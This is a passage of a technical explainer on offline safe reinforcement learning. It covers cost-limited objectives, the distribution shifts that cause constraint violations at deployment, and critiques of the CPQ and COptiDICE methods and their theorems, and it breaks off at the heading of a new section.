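# Constraint violations by offline safe reinforcement learning when deployment differs from the logged data

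## Cost limits, logged data and the ways deployment can differ

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed log of past behaviour, with no further trials, to earn reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting, which is dangerous when a mistake could cause a high-speed collision. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) is aimed at settings such as self-driving cars and industrial control systems, where the operator already holds records, including some of dangerous attempts, and cannot let a program make new dangerous attempts as it learns.

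The program learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given the current state. Take a simulated car that has to reach a goal on a floor scattered with hazards. The state is a list of sensor readings that show how near the hazards are, where the goal is and how fast the car is moving. An action is a pair of control signals. The car receives reward for progress towards the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside a hazard. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cost convention for Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents DSRL, the standard benchmark in this field, which includes 1,671 recorded episodes of a task of this type. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the highest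 total cost of any episode in the log is 120.

A log stores one transition per step, consisting of the state, action, reward, cost and next state. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever drove the car during recording, and it may be a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. Most of the problems arise because the log shows only what followed the actions the driver took, not what would have followed the alternatives.

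### The objective

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of sequential decisions with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, costs and an upper limit on expected total cost. Written out step by step, the task that Liu and colleagues set is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le\kappa .$$

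Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, so the two sums are the total reward and total cost of one episode, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the episodes that the new policy $\pi$ would produce. The log has only episodes that other policies produced, so a program that trains offline has to estimate both the average reward and the average cost of $\pi$.

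Many papers, including Xu and colleagues', instead use a discounted cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. This is mathematically convenient, but a limit on discounted cost is not equivalent to a limit on total cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that enters a hazard at step 300 and stays for 20 steps has a total cost of 20 and a discounted cost of about 0.9.

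### What an average permits

The constraint in the CMDP is soft because it limits the average total cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. If the car has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 100 in a tenth, its average is 10, and it meets a cost limit of 10 despite spending 100 steps of one episode in a hazard. The same car would violate a hard constraint, which requires every step of every episode to satisfy the safety condition.

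*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, several of which fall between those two. One requires the total cost of an episode to stay under the limit with probability 1. Another caps the probability that an episode contains any violation. A second car, which spends exactly 10 steps in a hazard every episode, shows how much the choice of constraint matters.

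| Over ten episodes | Nine at cost 0, one at cost 100 | All ten at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 10 | 10 |
| Episodes with a total above 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Episodes with any step in a hazard | 1 | 10 |

The soft constraint does not distinguish between these cars. The steady car is probably better if the hazard is a patch of rough ground, but much worse if the hazard is a pedestrian.

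A limit on average cost also limits how often disasters can happen. Because costs are never negative, at most a fraction $\kappa/x$ of episodes can cost $x$ or more, so with a true average of 10, at most one episode in ten can cost 100 or more. The first car is exactly at that bound. But the bound depends on the true average, and testers can only estimate it from a sample. If one episode in ten is a disaster, a test of 20 episodes will include no disasters about 12% of the time.

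Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, argue that soft constraints are unacceptable in safety-critical industry. In principle, setting the cost limit to zero makes the constraint hard, because an average of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost is zero. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses this formulation, with a cost of 0 or 1 for each state and a required total of zero. A learned estimate of future cost is almost never exactly zero, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so applying the limit literally would rule out almost every policy. A hard constraint also makes sense only from feasible states, those from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation. A car already sliding into a hazard, for example, cannot satisfy the constraint whatever it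 does.

The literature uses "safe" loosely, so the word in a paper's title does not show which constraint the paper imposes. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the field's goal as zero violations when the policy is in use, but the methods it lists include COptiDICE, which limits only expected cost.

### Normalized cost

To compare results across tasks, researchers divide a policy's measured cost by the cost limit. A policy counts as unsafe if this normalized cost is above 1. (When the limit is zero, Liu and colleagues add a small positive number to the numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a car's total cost is 20, the same driving has a normalized cost of 0.5 under a limit of 40 and 4 under a limit of 5.

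This matters for reading published tables, because papers use different limits. Liu and colleagues average over three limits, which are 10, 20 and 40 in some task families and 20, 40 and 80 in another. Zheng and colleagues use stricter limits, 10 in the harder family and 5 elsewhere. On a task named CarCircle, plain imitation of the whole log has a normalized cost of 3.74 in Liu and colleagues' results and 11.16 in Zheng and colleagues'. This threefold difference comes from the limits. Imitation ignores the limit, so the raw costs can be calculated from the normalized ones, and they are roughly 64 and 56. The imitator in Zheng and colleagues' results therefore spent slightly less time in violation, despite its higher normalized cost.

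Averaging normalized cost over several limits can also hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 15 under every limit has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 for limits of 10, 20 and 40. The mean is 0.875, which counts as safe, even though the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

### A price on cost

The most common way to handle the limit during training is to turn it into a price. The program maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that the training procedure adjusts as it goes:

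$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi(s)-\kappa)\big].$$

$V_r^\pi(s)$ and $V_c^\pi(s)$ are the future reward and future cost that policy $\pi$ would collect from state $s$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. It rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it. Suppose a shortcut gains the car 6 units of reward but adds 12 steps in a hazard, each with a cost of 1. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty is 2.4, so the car should take the shortcut. When $\lambda$ is 0.8, the penalty is 9.6, and the car should go round. Wachi and colleagues attribute this approach's popularity to simple algebra. When reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of the combined score is $V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s)$, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement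 learning problem.

The right Lagrange multiplier is hard to find. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) update it with a feedback controller. The traditional update reacts to the accumulated violation, so the multiplier overshoots and oscillates, and the policy violates the constraint along the way. Their method adds terms that react to the current violation and its rate of change. The Lagrangian baselines in DSRL use this version.

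Setting the multiplier requires a measure of cost, however. In online training, the program can drive a few episodes and count the steps in hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that when the multiplier was set from a learned estimate of cost, bias in the estimate was enough to prevent the program from learning safe policies, so the method uses the real cost of each training episode instead. Offline, the program can't run training episodes, so only the estimate is available.

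### Why cost is harder to estimate than reward

The learned function that supplies the estimate is a cost critic: it takes a state and an action and predicts the cost that will follow. The usual training rule pushes the prediction towards

$$Q_c(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

that is, the cost logged at this step plus the critic's own prediction for the next one. The cost $c$ and the next state $s'$ come from the log. The next action $a'$ comes from the new policy. If nobody in the log ever took $a'$ in $s'$, the critic's value there is a guess, and the rule copies the guess into the estimate for the step before, and then into the one before that.

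A reward critic learns by the same rule and makes the same sort of error, but its errors often do no harm. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that a reward critic only has to put the actions in the right order. Suppose two actions have true future rewards of 100 and 90 and the critic predicts 60 and 50. Both predictions are 40 too low, but the car still picks the better action. A cost critic also has to get the level right, because its estimates are compared with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the true future costs are 12 and 8, and the critic predicts 9 and 5. The order is right and each prediction is only 3 too low, but both actions now look acceptable even though the first exceeds the limit.

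The contrast is not quite absolute, because the scale of the reward estimate also matters once the program trades reward against cost with a given weight on cost. Still, Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their test results. They find that small biases rarely spoil performance in standard offline learning, but that under a cost limit, underestimating cost removes the penalty and makes the policy unsafe, while overestimating it makes the policy too conservative.

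Training tends to produce the more dangerous of the two errors, underestimating cost, because a program that searches for the action with the lowest predicted cost favors actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 12, and each prediction is off by 3, up or down with equal chance. The lowest prediction will almost certainly be 9. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this effect and how it accumulates through the update rule, and shows a standard Lagrangian algorithm that badly underestimates cost and exceeds its cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of violations. Both papers study programs that can still collect new data, whereas an offline program has the same bias and cannot correct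 it through experience.

The usual defence is to train several cost critics and estimate cost as their average plus a multiple of their spread, so that disagreement among them raises the estimate. Guo and colleagues do this offline. A common precaution for reward is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Xu and colleagues leave this out for cost, where the lower estimate is the optimistic one.

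### Four ways deployment can differ from the log

Offline methods add a second constraint to limit this guesswork. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual form, which is to maximize reward subject to the cost limit and to $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $D$ measures how far the new policy's action choices depart from it. Many of these papers use "distribution shift" to mean only this departure. The term can also mean any difference between the training data and what the policy encounters in deployment. In that wider sense there are at least four kinds of shift, and most training objectives directly address only one.

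Deployment can differ from the log when the new policy takes an unlogged action in a familiar state. For example, every logged driver may have braked when approaching a gap between two hazards, but the new policy accelerates. Researchers call actions that are rare in or absent from the log out-of-distribution (OOD). The divergence term penalizes them, and other methods raise their predicted cost or avoid evaluating them. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this pessimism about out-of-dataset actions the dominant design principle of offline learning.

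Guo and colleagues prove that if the divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy is at most $\delta$ in every state, the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by no more than an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is relative to the behaviour policy's cost, not the cost limit, so a policy that closely copies a reckless driver will also be reckless. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\delta$ is below about 0.00005.

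The policy can also reach unlogged states through its own choices. After accelerating through the gap, the car arrives at the next bend faster than any logged car did. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, argue that the field has neglected this problem. Typical algorithms train the policy only in logged states, so its behaviour in other states is uncontrolled, and each bad action can carry it further from the data. Suppressing unlogged actions helps indirectly by closing one route into such states. Mao and colleagues also add random noise to logged states and train the policy to steer from there back to logged states of high value, which made their policies more robust to disturbances. However, they measure value by reward, and the most rewarding state for a car to return to may be right beside a hazard.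 They tested the method on tasks such as those of D4RL, a benchmark without cost limits.

The environment or the states in which episodes begin may also change, for example when the floor is wet, the tyres are worn or the hazards have moved. Even a policy that copies the logged actions perfectly can then exceed its limit, because those actions no longer lead to the logged next states. Keeping $D$ small does not prevent this, since $D$ compares only policies, not environments. DSRL's navigation tasks draw a random starting state for every episode, and its driving tasks randomize traffic and maps, so a test episode may start in a state absent from the log. This is ordinary randomness rather than a change in the environment, because the same random process produced the log. Such tests measure how well the log covers one environment, and Liu and colleagues leave environmental change to future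 benchmarks.

Last, the user may change the cost limit. For example, they may decide that 40 steps in hazards is too many and ask for 5, while the car and the floor stay the same. In the objective above, $\kappa$ is fixed before training, and all but one of the methods in DSRL must be trained from scratch for each new value. The exception takes the limit as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on policies of this type, notes that value estimates become more important when the user requests a limit under which no behaviour policy operated.

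Changing the limit can also cause other shifts. A car that must cut its cost from 40 to 5 has to take different routes, and the log may hold few examples of them. Liu and colleagues find that training is hard at low limits because there are few safe episodes to learn from and many risky ones with high rewards.

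## Constraints-penalized Q-learning: treating unseen actions as unsafe

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with unlogged actions in familiar states. It treats any action that the log does not support as unsafe, whether or not it really is, and trains the policy to earn reward only through the remaining actions.

### Why a cost limit and closeness to the log can conflict

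The usual formulation of the offline problem instead combines the cost limit $l$ with a cap $\xi$ on the divergence $D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$ between the new policy and the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues call this approach naive. They argue that if the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that stays close to the log copies some of the unsafe behaviour, and that the two constraints may be impossible to satisfy together.

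Suppose the log contains a single decision, at a gap between two hazards. Half the drivers go round, with a future cost of 4, and half cut through, with a future cost of 30. A policy that copies the log exactly has an average cost of 17. To meet a limit of 10, the new policy can cut through at most 23% of the time. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, a policy that cuts through 23% of the time is about 0.15 away from the log. With $\xi=0.1$, no policy satisfies both constraints. With $\xi=0.7$, the closeness constraint excludes no policy, because even one that always cuts through is within 0.7 of the log.

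The conflict is avoidable, but only with a suitable $\xi$, which is hard to choose. If nine in ten drivers had cut through, the smallest workable $\xi$ would be about 1.3, and that proportion can differ between states.

Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict but lowers reward, because reckless drivers also record fast stretches that incur no safety cost. Xu and colleagues want a policy that stitches those stretches together with the careful drivers' detours. In their experiments, one naive combination needed two Lagrange multipliers, one for safety cost and one for closeness to the log. The multipliers rose in turn as the program tried to satisfy one constraint and then the other, and reward lost its influence on the policy. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, still describes safety, reward and closeness to the log as competing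 objectives.

### The three steps of the algorithm

CPQ drops the closeness constraint and puts the caution into the cost critic. Its first step changes the critic's training objective to

$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\mathcal T^\pi Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the log and $\mathcal T^\pi Q_c(s,a)$ is the cost critic's usual training target. The distribution $\nu$ produces OOD actions, and the second term lowers the loss when the critic assigns them a high cost. The squared error keeps the estimates for logged actions near their targets but doesn't apply to unlogged actions, so their estimates rise.

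CPQ detects out-of-distribution (OOD) actions with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress each logged action, given its state, into a short code and rebuild the action from that code. Training keeps the codes of logged actions close to a standard normal distribution. Unfamiliar actions tend to get codes far from it, so CPQ flags an action as OOD when the KL divergence between its code distribution and the standard normal is at least a threshold $d$. At each logged state in a training batch, CPQ draws ten actions from the current policy, flags the OOD ones and raises their average predicted cost. If it flags none, the critic trains as usual.

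The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as an extension of conservative Q-learning, an offline method that has no cost limits and lowers the predicted reward of actions the policy favors. Xu and colleagues explain that they could not just raise the predicted cost of every action the policy favors, because many of those actions are in the log and the change would distort estimates that the data support.

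During training, the program increases the weight $\alpha$ until the flagged actions have an average predicted cost of 1.5 times the limit. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $d$ at a percentile of the logged actions' divergences. They tried the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles, and the 75th worked best. At that setting, about a quarter of the logged actions would count as unfamiliar. They report that CPQ was sometimes more cautious than the limit required, with a measured cost below it, because the detector had flagged actions that were in the log.

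The second step trains the reward critic. A Lagrangian update, which would subtract a multiple of $Q_c$ from the reward, worked badly in preliminary experiments. The cost critic is now deliberately distorted, and its inflated estimates spill over onto logged actions that resemble the flagged ones. CPQ therefore uses the cost estimate only as a pass-or-fail filter on the predicted future reward $Q_r$:

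$$\tilde Q_r(s,a)=\begin{cases}Q_r(s,a)&\text{if } Q_c(s,a)\le l,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward critic trains towards the logged reward plus the discounted average of these filtered values at the next step,

$$Q_r(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\tilde Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

so future reward counts only if it comes through actions whose predicted cost is within the limit. The third step trains the policy to maximize the same filtered value at logged states:

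$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

Take a logged state and a cost limit of 10, so that the target for flagged actions is 15.

| Action at a logged state | Predicted future cost | Predicted future reward | Reward after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round (logged) | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Cut through (logged) | 14 | 80 | 0 |
| Accelerate between the hazards (not logged) | 15 | 90 | 0 |

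The policy learns to go round, although the other two actions have higher estimated rewards. The result is the same whether the critic's estimate for the unlogged action is 15 or 150, whereas a Lagrangian penalty would depend on the size of that invented number. The filter also affects earlier decisions. If the current policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the future reward passed back to the previous step is 25 before discounting, compared with 67 without the filter. This lowers the value of routes that lead to reckless driving until the policy stops driving recklessly there.

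The filter works as a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If going round were worth −5, a filtered action worth 0 would look better. The filter also applies the limit at every state separately, which is stricter than the CMDP's limit on the average over whole episodes. In a state where every action has a predicted cost above 10, every action scores zero, so the objective does not favor a cost of 12 over a cost of 500.

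### A state that the log does not contain

The car in the earlier example reaches a bend faster than any logged car did. The cost critic still predicts a cost for each action, because a neural network returns a number for any input. It might predict 7 for holding the current course when the true future cost is 25.

Training doesn't correct this, because the squared error, the cost penalty and the policy objective all draw their states from the log, which doesn't include the fast bend. The autoencoder learned from the same states, so its assessment of an action at the fast bend would be another extrapolation. The filter shapes the policy only during training and doesn't check actions while the car is driving. Even if an engineer applied the filter at the bend, the action would pass, since 7 is below 10.

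Xu and colleagues write that they "do not care about out-of-distribution states" because all the states used in training come from the log. That is true of training, but a deployed policy can encounter states that are not in the log.

Penalizing unlogged actions prevents only one way of reaching such states. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) points out that random variation in the environment can lead a policy outside the log even when it takes a logged action in a logged state. The paper defines an OOD action as one that the behaviour policy does not choose in a given state, even if it appears elsewhere in the log. For example, a log may contain plenty of hard braking on straights but none on bends. A detector therefore has to judge the state and the action together, which makes it least reliable where the state is new.

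### What the theorems establish

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about CPQ. Theorem 1 concerns an idealized critic that stores a separate number for each pair of state and action and makes exact updates. For a fixed $\alpha$, training converges to

$$\hat Q_c^\pi = Q_c^\pi+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\left[\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}\right].$$

$Q_c^\pi$ is the true future cost, and $\hat Q_c^\pi$ is the learned estimate. The matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the new policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The ratio $\nu/\pi_\beta$ is how often the detector's distribution produces an action divided by how often the behaviour policy took it. In the theorem, an action is OOD when this ratio is at least $1/\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$.

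The aim is to choose $\alpha$ large enough that every OOD action at a logged state has an estimate of at least $l$. To find such an $\alpha$, the proof multiplies an inequality by $I-\gamma P^\pi$. That is legitimate only if the matrix has no negative entries, and Xu and colleagues state that it has none. This is wrong. Suppose there are two state-action pairs, each of which always leads to the other, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then

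$$I-\gamma P^\pi=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.3&4.7\\4.7&5.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

It is the inverse that never has negative entries, because it equals the sum $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$, in which every term is non-negative.

The theorem's conclusion survives with a different $\alpha$. The first term of the sum is $I$, and the remaining terms can only add to it. For an OOD action, therefore,

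$$\hat Q_c^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\; Q_c^\pi(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

and the estimate reaches the limit whenever

$$\alpha\;\ge\;2\epsilon\,\max_{s,a}\big(l-Q_c^\pi(s,a),\,0\big).$$

The correction changes both the argument for $\alpha$ and its size. If the matrix acts on $l-Q_c^\pi$, as it acts on $Q_c^\pi$ elsewhere in the proof, the published condition becomes $2\epsilon\max(l(1-\gamma)-c,\,0)$, where $c$ is the cost of a single step. With a limit of 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is at most $0.2\epsilon$. If an action only just qualifies as OOD and costs nothing, and the policy then returns to logged actions, the published weight raises the action's cost estimate from 0 to 0.1. This is far below the limit, so the action passes the filter. The corrected weight is $20\epsilon$, which raises the estimate to 10.

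The slip should not have affected the experiments, because the program tunes $\alpha$ automatically. But this tuning gives a weaker assurance than the theorem, which concerns every OOD action. The tuning rule stops when the average estimate over flagged actions reaches its target. With a target of 15, two flagged actions with estimates of 25 and 5 satisfy the rule, even though the one at 5 passes the filter.

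The first of two results in Theorem 2 is that, after enough training, $\hat V_c(s)\le l$ at every logged state, where $\hat V_c(s)$ is the policy's average future cost according to the learned critic. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policy will satisfy the safety constraint, but the theorem doesn't show that the bound on the estimated cost also holds for the true cost. It assumes a bound $\delta$ on the reward critic's errors but makes no assumption about the cost critic's errors.

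Theorem 1 offers a way to fill the gap. With exact updates, the learned estimate equals the true cost plus an amount that is never negative, so keeping the estimate at or below $l$ also keeps the true cost at or below $l$. This works only if the updates are exact at every state the policy visits. That assumption rules out a critic that predicts 7 at the fast bend when the true cost is 25. The guarantee also fails at logged states where the filter rejects every action, because the policy must still act there and every action has an estimate above $l$.

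The second statement bounds the gap between the learned reward value and that of the best safe policy obtainable from the log:

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,G(\epsilon)\,\sqrt{\delta},\qquad G(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g(\epsilon)}} .$$

$g(\epsilon)$ is the behaviour policy's lowest visiting probability among the states that the new policy reaches. With $\gamma=0.995$, the value in the experiments, and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can collect more than 200 in discounted reward. The bound falls below 200 only if $\delta$ is below about $8\times10^{-9}$, an accuracy that a neural network is unlikely to reach. A supporting theorem in the appendix also has a factor of $\epsilon$ in its statement but $1-\epsilon$ in its proof. Xu and colleagues suggest tuning $\epsilon$ to make $G$ small, and the two versions would require changing $\epsilon$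 in opposite directions.

The same supporting proof contains the best argument for penalizing actions alone. If the new policy takes only actions that the behaviour policy might have taken, it reaches only states that the behaviour policy might have reached. This holds as long as episodes start in the same way and the environment responds in the same way, so it does not apply on a wet floor. Even when it holds, a finite log of continuous sensor readings leaves out almost all the states that the drivers might have reached.

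### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots earn reward for moving forward by applying torque at their joints. The cost of each step is the amount of torque, on the reasoning that high torque wears out motors. The limit on discounted total cost is 30, which allows a steady cost of about 0.15 per step at $\gamma=0.995$.

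Each robot's log contains 2 million samples. Half come from a safe policy trained online to respect the limit of 30, and half from an unsafe policy trained for reward alone. The mixture is meant to resemble data from operators who are usually careful but sometimes take risks for a better result. Every method trains on the same log for 500,000 steps. After every 5,000 steps, the researchers run the current policy for ten episodes and record its average reward and cost.

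CPQ got higher rewards than the two naive combinations while keeping its average cost within the limit. The combination built on the offline method BEAR is the one whose two multipliers rose alternately. The one built on BCQ did better than the BEAR combination, but its learning curves zigzagged. A third method, which trains its critics without guarding against unlogged actions, diverged on all three robots. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate only the safe half of the log, to check whether CPQ does more than copy careful behaviour.

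These results support the argument about mixed logs, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar states, partly because the cost is based on torque, which depends only on the action. A given action therefore has the same immediate cost in an unfamiliar state as in a familiar one. A car's cost depends on where the hazards are, so an ordinary steering command can cause a collision in an unfamiliar position. The torque cost also builds up gradually, with nothing like the single disastrous episode that an average can hide.

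The tests do not vary the environment either. Xu and colleagues describe the evaluation episodes as separate from the training distribution, but report no change to the robots' bodies, the physics or how episodes begin. They keep the proportion of safe to unsafe data at one half throughout, but vary the detector's threshold and, in one further test, the cost limit.

### Extending the penalty to states

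In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran CPQ on nine simulated tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on six, and they attribute the violations to OOD states at test time. This explanation fits CPQ's design, which does not address such states, but they measured only cost, not how far the visited states were from the log. The violations could also come from unlogged actions that the detector missed or from poor estimates at logged states.

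Pessimism about states is as old as CPQ. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) presents an offline method that assigns lower values to OOD states than to familiar ones, and reports better performance than methods that consider only OOD actions. The method concerns reward rather than a cost limit.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues bring states into the cost penalty. Their autoencoder generates states and actions together, whereas CPQ's generates only actions for a given state. A second network identifies the generated pairs that would exceed the remaining cost allowance, and training raises their predicted cost. They call all such pairs OOD, even those that appear in the log. The policy objective still draws its states from the log, so the new estimates influence the policy only indirectly, through the cost critic's weights, which are shared across all states.

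Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) take this approach further in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*. Their autoencoder generates state-action pairs to match a given cost allowance and a score for upcoming danger. They set both values slightly outside the log's range to generate pairs that no logged driver produced, then keep those that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Training raises the predicted cost of these pairs and lowers their predicted reward, and the policy trains at the generated states as well as the logged ones.

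Both papers reuse the derivation of Theorem 1, including the multiplication by $I-\gamma P^\pi$, and the same repair works for both. The repaired result covers the pairs that the autoencoder generates. These pairs come from a model of the logged data, sampled slightly outside that data's distribution, and nothing ensures that they include the states a car would reach on a wet floor.

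## COptiDICE: an upper bound on cost computed from the log

CPQ has to assign a cost to actions that are not in the log. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), from about the same time, avoids this by working only with logged state-action pairs. It optimizes how often a new policy should visit each pair and estimates the policy's cost from the costs recorded there, without a cost critic.

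### Choosing how often to visit each logged pair

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and let $d^D(s,a)$ be the corresponding share in the log. COptiDICE starts from the problem

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}[R(s,a)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{d}[C(s,a)]\le\kappa .$$

The cost limit $\kappa$ applies to the average cost per step, so a limit of 0.1 allows roughly 100 steps in a hazard during a 1,000-step episode. $D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)$ is the average of $f(d/d^D)$ over the log, where $f$ is a convex function that equals zero when the two shares match, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for straying from the log. This penalty compares visits to state-action pairs, not just the choice of action within each state as the usual closeness term does, so it also penalizes a policy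 for spending its time in states that are rare in the log.

A second constraint, the flow constraint, ensures that some policy could actually produce the visits in $d$:

$$d(s')=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s').$$

Here $d(s')$ is the share of time spent in state $s'$, summed over all actions, $p_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next states. The time a car spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there. For example, it cannot spend half its time beyond the gap between the hazards without first getting past them.

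The program cannot sample from $d$ because it cannot run the new policy. Lee and colleagues therefore write everything in terms of the weight $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$. A weight of 2 means that the new policy should visit a state-action pair twice as often as the pair appears in the log. The policy's average cost is then a weighted average over the log, $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,C]$.

Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier: $\lambda$ for the cost limit and $\nu(s)$ for the flow through state $s$. The multiplier $\nu(s)$ ends up acting as an estimate of the state's future value. For given multipliers, the best weights have a closed form, which for $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ is

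$$w=\max\!\Big(0,\;1+\frac{e}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad e=R-\lambda C+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

The quantity $e$ is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the state's usual value after subtracting a penalty for its cost. Suppose the log contains a single decision, in which half the drivers go round the hazards and half cut through, and going round is worth 0.1 more after the penalty. The multiplier $\nu$ falls midway between the two values, so the advantages are 0.05 and −0.05. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the new policy goes round 75% of the time. With $\alpha=0.05$, they are 2 and 0, and it always goes round. With $\alpha=1$, they are 1.05 and 0.95, and it almost copies the log.

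Substituting this formula back leaves a single convex minimization over $\lambda$ and $\nu$. By contrast, a Lagrangian method with critics has to train the critics, the policy and the multiplier together, and Lee and colleagues expect this joint training to be unstable offline.

The weights still have to be turned into a policy. When states and actions are continuous, COptiDICE does this by weighted imitation:

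$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is ordinary imitation, except that a pair with weight 1.5 counts one and a half times and a pair with weight 0 doesn't count. Weighted imitation can fail even if the weights are good. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) constructs a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Weighted imitation picks the better policy when given the exact data distribution, but from a finite log it has a constant probability of picking the worse one. The result concerns reward, but the same step also determines which costly actions a policy copies.

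*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo et al., 2025) shows that OptiDICE, the version without a cost limit, can give zero weight to every action in a logged state, which leaves imitation with nothing to train on there. COptiDICE uses the same formula for its weights, so it should have the same problem. The states that a good policy avoids are often the dangerous ones. If a car skids into such a state, its policy may never have trained there, even if the log covers that state well.

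### Why the plain version exceeds the limit

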